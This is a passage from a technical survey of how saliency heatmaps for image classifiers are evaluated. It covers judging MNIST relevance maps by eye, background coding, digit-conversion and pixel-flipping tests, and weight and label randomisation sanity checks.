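| Why husky and not shih-tzu? | husky − shih-tzu | 0 | 3 |

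All three maps are faithful, but to different functions. Someone who read the first map as an answer to the third question would think that the dog's general shape ruled out a shih-tzu. Explaining the difference between two class scores also helps when "3" scores 5 and "8" scores 4.9, because the map then accounts for the 0.1 that decided the label.

The recipe is less convincing for "why husky and not any other dog?", where Elisha and colleagues subtract the sum of the other breeds' scores. If the husky and ten other breeds all have 3d in their scores, the shared features get 3 − 30 = −27 and look like overwhelming evidence against a husky. Subtracting the average instead would cancel them.

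Elisha and colleagues also devised four tests, two for different kinds of group question and two for different kinds of contrast within a group. They used these to compare ten combinations of method and network type, adapting every method to the question before testing it. The results rank the methods on each question, but they don't measure how much a user loses by reading an ordinary "why husky?" map as the answer to a different question.

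## Judging heatmaps by eye on handwritten digits

In many papers on heatmaps, researchers judge maps of a few MNIST digits by eye. Digits suit this well, as Bach and colleagues pointed out, because there are only ten classes and a person can name the evidence for and against each one. A vertical stroke suggests a 1, and so does the lack of a horizontal stroke at the top, since that stroke would make the digit a 7. With the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet contest, it would be much harder to list what a photograph must lack to count as a table lamp.

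Some papers print the digits black on white and others white on black, so it is clearer to call the strokes "ink" and everything else "background".

### Relevance maps of a 3 and a 4

Bach and colleagues trained two kinds of network on MNIST. The first was small, with two hidden layers of 400 neurons, and classified 98.25 per cent of the test digits correctly. They left the training digits in their original positions, which allowed them to compare the relevance maps with the places where each digit usually has ink. For pixel p and class k, they calculated

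dₖ(p) = (ink at p in all training images of k) / (ink at p in all training images).

If 3s supply 30 per cent of all the ink at a pixel, d₃ is 0.3 there.

They then showed the network one digit and computed the map for a different class. Strong positive relevance often fell on ink at pixels where the other class had a high d. For example, the lower part of a 2 had strong positive relevance for "6". The network still gave "6" a negative score, because the arc at the top of the 2, which a 6 lacks, had strong negative relevance.

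Bach and colleagues took this match as a sign that the maps are plausible. It is weaker evidence that they are faithful, because multiplying the image by dₖ would produce a map with the same property without using the network.

The second kind of network was larger, with three hidden layers of 1,296 neurons. It trained on digits shifted by up to 4 pixels, with random specks added to 10 per cent of the pixels, so that it would respond to a digit's shape and not its position. It reached 99.2 per cent accuracy after a million training steps. A version stopped after 10,000 steps reached about 97 per cent.

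The best-known interpretations of these heatmaps come from the larger networks. In the map of a 3 for the class "3", the middle horizontal stroke and the blank space on the left both had positive relevance. In the map of the same image for "8", the middle stroke was still positive, but the blank space was negative because an 8 would have strokes there to close its loops. Similarly, in the maps of a 4, the blank space at the top supported "4" and counted against "9", which would have a stroke there.

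The readings held for several samples of each digit, and replacing the ReLUs with an S-shaped function hardly changed them. But stopping the training early visibly spread positive and negative relevance over larger areas.

Bach and colleagues admitted that using digits has "a mild bias towards our method". One reason is that a network can learn digits well, which should make its maps informative. The other is that people and networks may differ less in how they recognise digits than in how they recognise photographs. This second reason matters more for judging by eye, because if a network uses the same evidence as a person, a map of what the person finds salient will look like a map of what the network uses, and a viewer can't tell which one a method has produced.

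### What a viewer can check

Samek and colleagues printed three heatmaps of one handwritten 3: the random map and the relevance map described earlier, and a third that colours the whole digit evenly. They consider the third map useless as an explanation because the highlighted pixels alone don't distinguish a 3 from an 8 or a 9, even though the map looks tidy and marks exactly the object a person would point to.

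This is a good reason to want more from a map than the outline of an object, but it doesn't prove that the whole-digit map is unfaithful. A network could raise the score for "3" wherever it finds ink in the shape of a 3, while the strokes that only an 8 has affect only the score for "8". The whole-digit map would then be a fair account of the score for "3". Samek and colleagues say that heatmaps need not match human intuition, but they also praise the relevance map because it does. In their experience, maps become more intuitive as classifiers become more accurate, though a match with intuition isn't guaranteed.

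Their other comparison on digits does not depend on anyone's opinion about which pixels matter. They rotated a digit slightly and computed maps with relevance propagation and with deconvolution for a network without pooling layers. The relevance map turned with the digit, but the deconvolution map did not.

Relevance propagation uses the neurons' activations, which depend on the image. The only image-specific information deconvolution uses in its backward pass is the record from max-pooling. This network had no max-pooling layers, so deconvolution produced essentially the same map for every 3. With those layers, the map would have adapted to the image.

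A viewer can also check by eye whether the maps for two classes differ and whether a map has negative values. Identical maps for "3" and "9" can't explain why the network preferred one class to the other. Maps without negative values, such as those from deconvolution, can't show what counts against a class.

These checks are useful for rejecting a method, but passing them proves little. For example, we can make a map without running a network by multiplying the ink at each pixel p by dₖ(p) − 0.1, where 0.1 is roughly the average of dₖ over the ten classes. This map turns with the digit, differs from class to class, and has positive and negative values, so it passes all three checks.

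### Why missing strokes can disappear from a map

A heatmap can show the evidence in the gap of a 3 only if the method can assign relevance to background pixels, which depends on how the images are coded. The basic relevance rule, like gradient times input, assigns zero relevance to a pixel coded 0, however much the network relies on that pixel being blank.

A classifier with two pixels shows the effect. Pixel m lies on the middle stroke, where a 3 and an 8 both have ink. Pixel g lies in the gap on the left, where only the 8 has ink. With 1 for ink and 0 for background, let

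score for "3" = m − g
score for "8" = m + g − 1.

A 3 has m = 1 and g = 0, so it scores 1 for "3" and 0 for "8". An 8 has ink at both pixels, so it scores 0 for "3" and 1 for "8".

Now code the background as −1 instead of 0. To keep every score the same, the formulas become (m − g)/2 for "3" and (m + g)/2 for "8". With a single layer, a pixel's relevance is its value multiplied by its weight. For the image of a 3, this gives:

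| Class | Pixel | Relevance if background is 0 | Relevance if background is −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "3" | Middle stroke (m) | 1 | 0.5 |
| "3" | Gap (g) | 0 | 0.5 |
| "8" | Middle stroke (m) | 1 | 0.5 |
| "8" | Gap (g) | 0 | −0.5 |

When background pixels have the value −1, the gap supports "3" and counts against "8", as in the maps from the larger networks. If the background value is 0 instead, the gap is blank in both maps, and the maps are identical even though the scores are 1 and 0. The difference in scores comes from the bias, which isn't assigned to any pixel.

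For the larger networks, Bach and colleagues coded ink as 1 and background as −1 to encourage evidence on both. If they had used 0 for background, the missing strokes could not have appeared in their maps. The epsilon and alpha-beta rules have the same limitation, since they also multiply pixel values by weights. For the small network, Bach and colleagues shifted the pixel values to average zero, which left the background with only weak inputs.

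This is the failure of input invariance that Kindermans and colleagues described, with 0 acting as the baseline. In the first coding, the baseline is a blank page. In the second, it is a uniform grey halfway between ink and background, so blank and inked pixels differ from it equally. Neither map is wrong, but only the second can be used to answer questions about missing strokes.

Choosing another digit as the baseline also reveals blank areas that count as evidence for a digit. Using a small network, Bach and colleagues compared a 2 with the 6 that most resembled it. In one of the resulting heatmaps, the blank area where the 6 has its long left arc got positive values for "2".

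*What is Missing?* (2026), which studies neurons that respond to the absence of something, argues that maps for an image's own class miss most of the evidence from absences. As a different remedy, it recommends also computing the map for a class on images of other classes. In the two-pixel example with 0 for background, the map for "3" on an image of an 8 gives m a relevance of 1 and g a relevance of −1. Ink in the gap counts against "3", so a viewer can infer that a blank gap helps. The paper warns that negative values may also be noise and don't by themselves prove that the network responds to an absence.

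The same multiplication makes some maps look better than others. *Null importance* (2026) compares five methods on MNIST by eye: the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, SHAP and a variant called MinSHAP. Gradient times input gives a clearer pattern than the plain gradient because it reduces the attributions of pixels whose values are close to zero, which on a digit are the background. This may remove noise, but it may also remove evidence from missing strokes. In the two-pixel classifier, the plain gradient for "3" is 1 for m and −1 for g, which shows that the gap matters, but gradient times input leaves the gap out of the map of a 3, which makes the map neater.

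*Null importance* also points out that the methods define an unimportant pixel differently, so their maps can differ even when none is wrong. A viewer who picks the clearest of the five maps may therefore be choosing between definitions rather than judging which map is most accurate.

### Scoring maps against the outline of the digit

Visual judgement varies from person to person, but Bach and colleagues deliberately did not replace it with a measure of how much of a map's relevance falls on the ink. Such a measure would give a high value to the whole-digit map of a 3 and a low value to a map that marked the gap on the left. They supported their choice with a pixel-flipping test, in which changing the most relevant background pixels quickly lowered the score for the correct class and turned 3s into 8s.

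They make the same point about photographs, where bottles may be evidence for a dining table, or sky for an aeroplane on the ground.

The argument is sound, but it makes heatmaps harder to judge by eye. Once relevance on the background can count as evidence, a viewer can justify almost any map. They can say that relevance on the ink identifies the digit and that relevance beside it marks a stroke that could have been there.

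*Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) takes the 100 highest-ranked pixels from each method and colours them by whether they fall on the digit or the background. It praises its own method, DFAX, for finding key pixels of the digit and "critical background pixels". It criticises GroupSHAP, which attributes the output to groups of features, for choosing pixels that form only a faint outline and otherwise look almost random. DLIME, a variant of LIME, did poorly because it mostly chose the outermost pixels.

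The objection to DLIME is fairly convincing, because the edge of an MNIST image is nearly always blank and so contains almost no information about which digit the image shows. Even so, a network might react to ink there. The praise for DFAX is harder to assess from the pictures. A background pixel is critical if adding ink there would change the network's score, and a viewer can't know that without running the network on the changed image.

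### Turning an 8 into a 3

Shrikumar and colleagues devised an experiment that changes the image and produces a result people can both measure and see. If a heatmap method correctly identifies the strokes that distinguish an 8 from a 3, erasing the pixels it selects should turn the 8 into a 3.

For each image, they computed one map for the original class and one for the target class, and subtracted the second from the first. A pixel with a large positive difference supports "8" more than "3". They erased pixels in order, starting with the largest difference, and stopped when no positive differences remained or they had erased 157 pixels (20 per cent of the image). This limit is generous, since an average MNIST digit has only about 150 inked pixels.

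They measured the result by the change in log-odds, the logarithm of one class's probability divided by the other's. With softmax, this is simply the difference between the two class scores:

log(P("3") / P("8")) = score for "3" − score for "8".

In the two-pixel classifier with 0 for background, an 8 scores 0 for "3" and 1 for "8", so the log-odds of "3" against "8" are −1. Relevance for "8" is 1 at both pixels, while relevance for "3" is 1 at m and −1 at g. The difference is 0 at m and 2 at g, so the procedure erases only g. This changes the scores to 1 for "3" and 0 for "8", raising the log-odds from −1 to 1. The increase of 2 equals the difference in relevance at g. In a real network the increase need not equal the difference in relevance, because the effect of erasing one pixel can depend on the others.

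Shrikumar and colleagues ran the test on 1,000 images per conversion, using a convolutional network with 99.2 per cent accuracy. DeepLIFT with the RevealCancel rule raised the log-odds most. Guided backpropagation was poor at telling the classes apart, perhaps because it discards negative gradients. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input, and using 10 points on the path instead of 5 made little difference.

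They concluded from this last result that saturation is uncommon on MNIST. If so, tests on digits seldom expose one of the main faults of gradient times input, and a method that does well on them could still fail on a network where saturation is common.

They also chose their printed example with some care, using the test image on which gradient times input or integrated gradients had achieved the largest change when converting an 8 to a 6. This choice favoured the rival methods, whereas researchers often pick examples that flatter their own.

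Lundberg and Lee (2017) repeated the conversion from 8 to 3 with the same trained network in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP. They erased 20 per cent of the pixels in 20 randomly chosen images and compared four methods: the original DeepLIFT, a newer version designed to approximate Shapley values better, LIME and Kernel SHAP. Like LIME, Kernel SHAP fits a linear formula to masked copies of the image, but it weights the copies so that the fitted numbers estimate Shapley values. They report that methods with better estimates of Shapley values performed better.

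The comparison used only twenty images, and it was uneven because the methods explained different quantities. Both versions of DeepLIFT explained a normalised score from before the softmax, while SHAP and LIME explained the model's final output. LIME and SHAP also needed 50,000 samples for each explanation, compared with a single backward pass for DeepLIFT. To improve LIME's performance, Lundberg and Lee modified it to treat each pixel of the digit separately instead of grouping pixels into patches.

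The number of samples also affects how a map looks. *Null importance* sampled 7,300 masked combinations for SHAP and got rather diffuse maps, which it notes might become clearer with more combinations. A viewer who saw only the diffuse map couldn't tell whether the network relied on many scattered pixels or too few combinations had been sampled.

Converting digits by erasure has a larger gap as a test of heatmaps, because it can only remove ink. It can turn an 8 into a 3 but not the reverse, so it never tests whether a heatmap correctly marks a missing stroke. A method that gives every background pixel a value of zero isn't penalized. The pixel-flipping test covers this case because it can add ink as well as remove it.

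### Confirmation bias

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* objects that judging heatmaps by eye is open to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence more readily when it fits what one already believes. An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness without using any classifier, yet its output can look very much like a heatmap, and the edges it marks can coincide with the features that seem to justify the label. A person who expects the network to use those features may accept the picture as an explanation.

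Digit images are especially prone to this problem because their background pixels are 0, so gradient times input produces a map in the shape of the digit whatever the gradient is. The shape remains visible even when the network was trained on shuffled labels.

Some direct evidence suggests that people judge explanations by what they expect, though it comes from text rather than digits. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) had people rate highlighted words meant to explain a language model's answers. Participants preferred highlights made by other people to those from integrated gradients, but only when the answer was correct. The paper suggests that participants agreed on which words should support a correct answer and rated highlights higher when they matched those words. It calls this "explanation confirmation bias".

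*Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) found that people agree more readily with image heatmaps that cover too much of an object than with those that cover too little. If this holds for digits, viewers would tend to favour the whole-digit map of a 3, which Samek and colleagues considered useless. People's judgement of a map can also bias their judgement of the classifier. The systematic review *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reports that people tend to infer that an AI is correct when its saliency map highlights informative areas.

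Lundberg and Lee give human intuition a more positive role, assuming that a good explanation of a model should agree with explanations from people who understand that model. They tested this with models simple enough to describe in a few sentences. In one, three men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and together won $5, a dollar for each correct answer by the best of them. Lundberg and Lee asked 52 people how much of the money each man had earned. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. In this problem and another about symptoms of illness, people's answers agreed much better with SHAP than with the other methods.

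This study avoids the main objection to human judgement, because the participants knew exactly how the model worked. It shows that Shapley values match many people's idea of a fair division. But, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, people who understood a network that well wouldn't need a heatmap. A viewer's intuition about a handwritten 3 is about how people recognise the digit, not how the network does.

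In *Aggregating explainability methods for neural networks stabilizes explanations*, Rieger and Hansen (2019) averaged the heatmaps from several methods and checked the results by eye and with other tests. They accept that visual inspection can mislead, but write that there is "no better way available" to check whether an explanation agrees with intuitive human understanding. In their conclusion, however, they call visual inspection "an inherently misleading metric".

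The two statements are compatible if the first is about plausibility and the second about faithfulness. Rieger and Hansen's own results suggest that a method can do well on one and poorly on the other. Grad-CAM was among the best methods at matching the regions people had marked as important in photographs, but it came last in a test on MNIST and small pictures of clothing. That test compared the attributions for random sets of pixels with the drop in score when those pixels were removed. Some of this difference may come from the images, since Grad-CAM's coarse maps suit a large object in a photograph better than a thin pen stroke.

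Looking at heatmaps is still a reasonable way to come up with ideas about a network, provided that the ideas could be shown to be wrong. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), a critique of saliency maps for game-playing programs, found that researchers often published readings that nobody could refute. One of its examples is a claim that a program had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation would count against that. The reading of a 3 is much easier to refute, because it predicts that drawing strokes into the gap will lower the score for "3" and raise the score for "8". A viewer who writes down such a prediction before changing the image can't adjust the reading to fit the result.

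## Comparing heatmaps from trained and randomised networks

If a heatmap reflects what a network has learned, replacing the network's weights with random numbers should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* that networks with random weights gave maps similar to those from trained networks, both visually and by numerical measures. Their longer paper, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned the comparison into two tests and found that the problem affects some methods much more than others.

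### Randomising the weights

The tester computes a heatmap from a trained network, replaces the last layer's weights with random numbers and computes the map again. The tester then repeats this with the layer below randomised as well, and continues down to the first layer, until no learned weights remain. In a variant, the tester randomises one layer at a time and keeps the others as trained, to show which layers the map depends on.

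*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* applied the test to Inception v3, a convolutional network for ImageNet photographs, in 17 stages. It also used small networks for MNIST and for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. Besides looking at the maps, the researchers compared them with four measures:

- Rank correlation of the absolute values, which compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels. A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.
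- Rank correlation of the signed values.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two maps by their average, spread and pattern.
- A correlation between the directions of the edges in each part of the two maps.

Two maps of pure noise score close to 0 on all four.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM gave clearly different maps once the weights were random, but guided backpropagation did not. Neither did guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. For a network that estimated children's ages from X-rays of their bones, the guided backpropagation map looked virtually the same as the map from a copy with completely random weights.

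*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) confirmed that part of this result came from a bug in the code, which kept the guided maps identical when early layers were randomised. This casts some doubt on the X-ray example. In the paper's own version of the test, randomising the last layer still left the guided map identical. The failure is therefore real but limited to the upper layers.

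For integrated gradients and gradient times input, how much the heatmap appears to change when the network is randomised depends on the measure. In heatmaps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline stayed visible after several stages of randomisation. The rank correlation of absolute values also stayed high, but the correlation of signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

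### Shuffling the labels

The second test randomises the training labels instead of the weights. The researchers shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 7 might be labelled "2", and trained a new network until its answers matched more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. Such a network has memorised its training images and does no better than guessing on new ones. If a method gives the same maps for this network as for one trained on the true labels, its maps can't explain anything about how images relate to their labels. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* gives the hypothetical example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses.

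The best-known pictures from this test show a handwritten 0. The maps from the plain gradient and SmoothGrad changed substantially, and Grad-CAM's broke into more separate pieces. The guided backpropagation map changed visibly but still gave positive values to most of the digit. Many pixels changed sign in the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input, but the 0 was still easy to see. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes that most methods' maps of the 0 look very similar for the trained and randomised networks, although some numerical measures distinguish them.

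A faithful map of the 0 could well highlight the digit even if the network was trained on shuffled labels. The network still had to tell thousands of digits apart to memorise their labels, and MNIST images differ only in where the ink is. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) is therefore too strict in stating that such a network should produce maps that don't highlight anything useful for the original task. It would be more suspicious if the map also kept the same pattern of positive and negative values as the map from the network trained on the correct labels, because the two networks learned different things from the ink.

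### Why the digit stays visible

Gradient times input gives every black pixel a value of zero, whatever the network does. Take a row of six pixels with values (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1). Suppose the trained network's gradients at the two white pixels are 2 and −1, and a random network's are −1 and 3. The maps are then

trained: (0, 0, 0, 0, 2, −1)
random: (0, 0, 0, 0, −1, 3).

With absolute values, both maps highlight the two white pixels and leave the rest dark, and their rank correlation is 0.92. With signed values, the correlation is −1 because each white pixel has opposite signs in the two maps.

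*A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018), by two of the researchers who introduced integrated gradients, objects to the original workshop paper on the grounds that shared zeros can make unrelated heatmaps correlate highly. Nearly 80 per cent of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, and integrated gradients with a black baseline gives all of them zero. Two maps that share that many zeros, and whose other values are positive but unrelated, have a rank correlation of about 0.98. Comparing a map with pure noise wouldn't reveal this, because noise doesn't share the image's zeros.

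Sundararajan and Taly repeated the test on 50 MNIST images. When they kept the signs of the attributions, the correlation fell to zero as they randomised the network. When they took absolute values and left out the black pixels, it levelled off at about 0.4. They attributed this remaining correlation to multiplying by the image, since bright pixels tend to get larger products than grey ones. Even without a network, multiplying the same image by two random vectors gave an average correlation of 0.424.

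They also objected to how the maps were drawn. Scaling each map to its own range hides the fall in total attribution for the original label as the network loses its ability to recognise the digit. In a signed map of an 8, whole strokes had the same sign when the network was trained, but parts of the digit flipped sign when it was randomised.

This seems a good defence of the numbers that integrated gradients computes, but it is a weaker defence of the pictures people look at. Sundararajan and Taly concede that how viewers read these pictures needs more study. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, published after their reply, reports both kinds of correlation and warns that an analyst could easily accept a map from a network trained on shuffled labels.

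Another remedy is to leave out the multiplication. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) did this for integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, and both became sensitive to random weights. On MNIST with shuffled labels, the integrated gradients maps then looked random and showed almost no trace of the digit. However, without the multiplication, the maps lose completeness.

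*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* gives the wrong formula for integrated gradients on a linear model. For a model with weights w, it gives the attribution as (x − x′) × w/2. But the derivative of a linear score is w everywhere on the path, so its average is also w, and the attribution is (x − x′) × w. The halved formula also violates completeness, which requires the attributions to add up to the change in score. For f = 2a − b + 3c, the image (1, 1, 0) and a black baseline, the halved attributions are (1, −0.5, 0), which add up to 0.5, although the score rises by 1. The error affects only the scale, so the paper's conclusion that a random linear model gives a noisy copy of the image still holds.

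### Edges without training

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* also compared heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, which uses no classifier. Guided backpropagation and its variants, which did worst in the randomisation tests, produced the heatmaps most similar to that output.

A heatmap can show edges even when the network has learned nothing. The paper shows this with a network that slides a single filter over an image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. For example, if the filter computes −1 times a pixel plus 2 times its right-hand neighbour, and the image is a row of four black pixels (0) followed by four white ones (1), the ReLU is off where both pixels are black and on everywhere else. Away from the ends of the row, the derivative of the total with respect to each pixel is 0 for black pixels and 1 for white ones, except for the last black pixel before the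 boundary, where it is −1.

The weights −1 and 2 are arbitrary. In a plain area, every position has the same pattern of ReLUs on and off, so every pixel gets the same derivative. At an edge, the pattern changes, and the derivative usually does too. The plain gradient also behaves this way, yet it passes the randomisation test on deep networks. An edge-like heatmap is therefore a reason to test a method, but it doesn't show that the method's output doesn't depend on the network.

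### Why some backward rules ignore the upper layers

There are two main explanations for maps that survive randomisation of the upper layers. The first is that guided backpropagation partly redraws the image, as Nie and colleagues proved for random networks. It can do this because each convolutional filter covers only a small patch. For patches of 3 by 3 colour pixels, they estimate that about a thousand filters are enough to redraw the image closely. Neurons in a fully connected layer are not limited to small patches, and in their experiment a fully connected layer with 70,000 neurons gave a worse picture than a convolutional layer with 64 filters.

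They also tested VGG-16, an ImageNet network with 13 convolutional and 3 fully connected layers, with trained weights up to a chosen layer and random weights after it. Each additional stage of trained convolutional layers removed more of the background from the guided map. Loading the trained fully connected layers made almost no difference. They suggest that the neurons in the first fully connected layer all send back nearly the same picture, so the layers above can only change how strongly it appears.

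The second explanation covers the positive-only rule of relevance propagation. Sixt and colleagues point out that this rule multiplies relevance by a matrix of non-negative shares at every layer, and that after many such multiplications the pattern of relevance tends to depend little on the starting values.

A hypothetical network has two neurons in every layer and two pixels at the bottom. Each neuron passes 75 per cent of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 25 per cent to the other. The table shows the share of relevance that reaches the first pixel when all of it starts at one neuron.

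| Layers crossed | Relevance starts at the first neuron | Relevance starts at the second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| 5 | 51.6% | 48.4% |
| 10 | 50.05% | 49.95% |

After ten layers, the map is almost the same wherever the relevance started. Changing the class or randomising the top layer changes where the relevance starts, so it can hardly affect the map. In a real network, the maps all approach a pattern that depends on the image and the lower layers, so the pattern can still look like a sensible explanation.

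Sixt and colleagues proved that such chains converge to a single pattern under fairly mild conditions, then tested real networks on 200 images. They put two different random sets of relevance values into an upper layer, rather than randomising the weights, then passed both sets back and measured the angle between the results. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, a network with skip connections, nearly all the modified backward rules made the two sets almost parallel, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. The alpha-beta rule did so even with α = 2 and β = −1, the setting that Bach and colleagues used.

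The basic rule and DeepLIFT did not converge. Both let positive and negative relevance affect each other, and when Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction from DeepLIFT, it converged too. They also examined a common compromise that uses the basic rule in the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, its maps changed when the network was randomised, but mostly because areas of the same picture became stronger or weaker.

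As a result, maps for different classes become nearly identical. On a photograph with a cat and a dog, the positive-only rule gave almost the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel". Sixt and colleagues suspect that few people noticed this because images in MNIST and ImageNet usually contain one object, so there is little reason to make a map for a second class.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) criticises these theories for explaining known oddities without predicting new ones. It also notes that the modified rules have helped researchers find spurious correlations. It proposes reading the maps as the input information that the network uses, not as scores for the pixels. That reading fits the experiments with partly trained networks fairly well, but it leaves unexplained why the network chose one class over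 another.

### Does the choice of images decide the result?

An MNIST image contains a digit and nothing else. A trained network should respond to the digit, and a random one will probably respond to it too because there is nothing else to respond to. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that similar maps may therefore result from the images and not from the method. They designed tasks where a trained network has to look somewhere different from a random one:

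- They deleted the bottom half of a digit with probability one half and trained a network to recognise which images were incomplete. For an intact digit, its guided backpropagation map differed clearly from a random network's.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition. Both were 99 per cent accurate. The guided maps highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second.
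- They placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to label the pair by whichever belonged to a fixed group of five classes. In the printed example, the guided map highlighted only the espresso. Maps from a random network and from one without this training highlighted both photographs.

Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed all three tasks. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer either method, and that it may be too weak to distinguish between methods at all.

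The experiments refute the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the network, but not the narrower claim that it ignores the upper layers. Yona and Greenfeld compared trained networks with entirely random ones, so the networks also differed in their convolutional layers, which Nie and colleagues found to shape the guided map. A network that has learned to detect rectangles may filter out the digit long before the last layer. Randomising only the top layer of the rectangle network, or computing the map for another class, would test the narrower claim. Yona and Greenfeld also printed only a limited number of maps and reported no measure over a whole test set.

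Whether a method passes also depends on the type of network, so a result on one network may not hold for another. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) tested four methods on three networks that locate objects in photographs. Each combination was scored by eye on six criteria, such as whether the map from the random network looked like an edge drawing. On EfficientDet-D0, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients both scored 7. On Faster R-CNN, guided backpropagation scored 1 and integrated gradients 5. Guided backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only at ReLUs, and EfficientDet-D0 has none, so the two methods are identical on that network.

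### What randomisation leaves in place

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) wrote *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* after two kinds of test had given conflicting results. Guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP did badly on randomisation tests but clearly beat the gradient methods when researchers blurred the highest-ranked regions and measured the effect on the network's output. Binder and several co-authors had developed LRP, so they had a stake in which test was right, but their main arguments don't depend on that stake.

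One criticism of this comparison is that it favours speckled maps, including those from the plain gradient. SSIM is low when two maps have nothing in common, as with two independent samples of noise. A program that returned new random numbers every time would therefore get nearly the best possible score without using the network.

Their other arguments concern the network. Randomising from the top doesn't remove everything, so even a perfectly faithful map should keep some of its structure:

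- If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, nothing placed on top of them can respond to it. When Binder and colleagues randomised VGG-16 above its twelfth layer, plain areas such as grass and the surface of a lake stayed irrelevant.
- Skip connections carry information around the randomised weights. After they randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes were still correlated with the original scores, and the heatmap hardly changed.
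- Neurons with high activations tend to dominate whatever weights come next. Suppose two equally large groups of neurons differ tenfold in activation. By their theorem, the chance that random weights make the weaker group contribute more to a neuron with a positive input is about 3 per cent or less.

These arguments explain why maps might stay somewhat similar, but they don't justify a map that stays identical when randomising the last layer has completely changed the scores, or one that is the same for a cat and a dog.

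Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to decide whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass. They also suggest repairing the test by comparing the maps only at pixels to which the lower layers respond, or by first subtracting the part of the map that passes through skip connections. Both repairs have to be adapted to each network, so the test would be much less simple.

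If a method always gives the same map for the same network and image, passing the test shows that its maps depend on the weights. This dependence, which *Trustworthy Machine Learning* calls the "bare minimum requirement", is necessary for faithfulness but far from sufficient. For example, a method that reverses the sign of every value in a gradient map would have exactly the same correlations under randomisation as the gradient itself, but would be wrong about the direction of every pixel's effect.

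### From a sanity check to a statistical test

Weight randomisation is now a routine check, usually run alongside others. Jeanneret and colleagues applied it to the transformer they had designed to keep patches separate, and its heatmaps changed greatly. Randomising the final layer lowered the rank correlation more steeply than the ordinary correlation, so the choice of measure affects how sensitive a method looks.

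Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition*, used the randomisation test on Grad-CAM maps for a small network that recognises 38 hand signs. They report that this test and the deletion and insertion scores together confirm that the predictions depend on the signer's hand. The randomisation test can't add much support for that conclusion, because it can only show that the maps depend on what the network learned. A network that had learned to rely on classroom walls could also pass it.

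*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a more formal version of this test. The title refers to a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond, because the researchers deliberately did not correct for the large number of comparisons. The paper argues that random networks can serve the same purpose as the salmon, and that if an analysis finds an explanation in a random network, a similar finding in a trained network means little.

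The proposed test gives each explanation a score T for how well it fits its network. The researcher computes T for the trained network and for B randomised ones, and then calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks with T at least as high) / (B + 1).

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. With 100, it is about 0.01. The random networks can have entirely new weights, have new weights in only one block, or be trained on shuffled labels, and each choice tests something different.

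The paper applied this test to probes, simple classifiers that try to read a property from a network's internal activations. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on randomised copies of BERT. The paper calls passing such a test a "low bar".

The paper suggests the correlation between the attributions and the measured effects of changing the input as a possible T for attribution methods. But a faithful method should have a high T for any network, including a random one. For a linear classifier, gradient times input gives exactly the effect of blackening each pixel, whatever the weights are. T is then 1 for the trained network and for every random one, so p is also 1 and a perfect method fails the test.

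The test would make more sense for heatmaps if the researcher scored every map by how well it predicts the trained network's behaviour. A method would pass if the trained network's own map scored better than maps from random networks. An edge detector would fail because it gives the same map for every network. Gradient times input on a linear classifier would normally pass.

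## Removing pixels and measuring the drop in score

A randomisation test can show that a heatmap depends on the network's weights, but not that it ranks the pixels correctly. Perturbation tests check the ranking more directly. The tester alters pixels in the order in which the heatmap ranks them and records how the class score changes. If the heatmap is faithful, altering the top-ranked pixels should lower the score quickly. But the altered images look unlike anything in the training data, and the score may also fall because of that.

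### Flipping the pixels of a digit

Bach and colleagues ran an early version of this test on one of their larger MNIST networks, using 1,011 threes and 983 fours. They had coded ink as 1 and background as −1, so multiplying a pixel by −1 turns ink into background and background into ink. They flipped pixels in several orders and averaged the network's predictions over all the images of each digit:

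- Background pixels with the highest positive relevance first. The prediction for the correct digit fell fast, and threes turned into eights, as a visual reading of the heatmaps would suggest.
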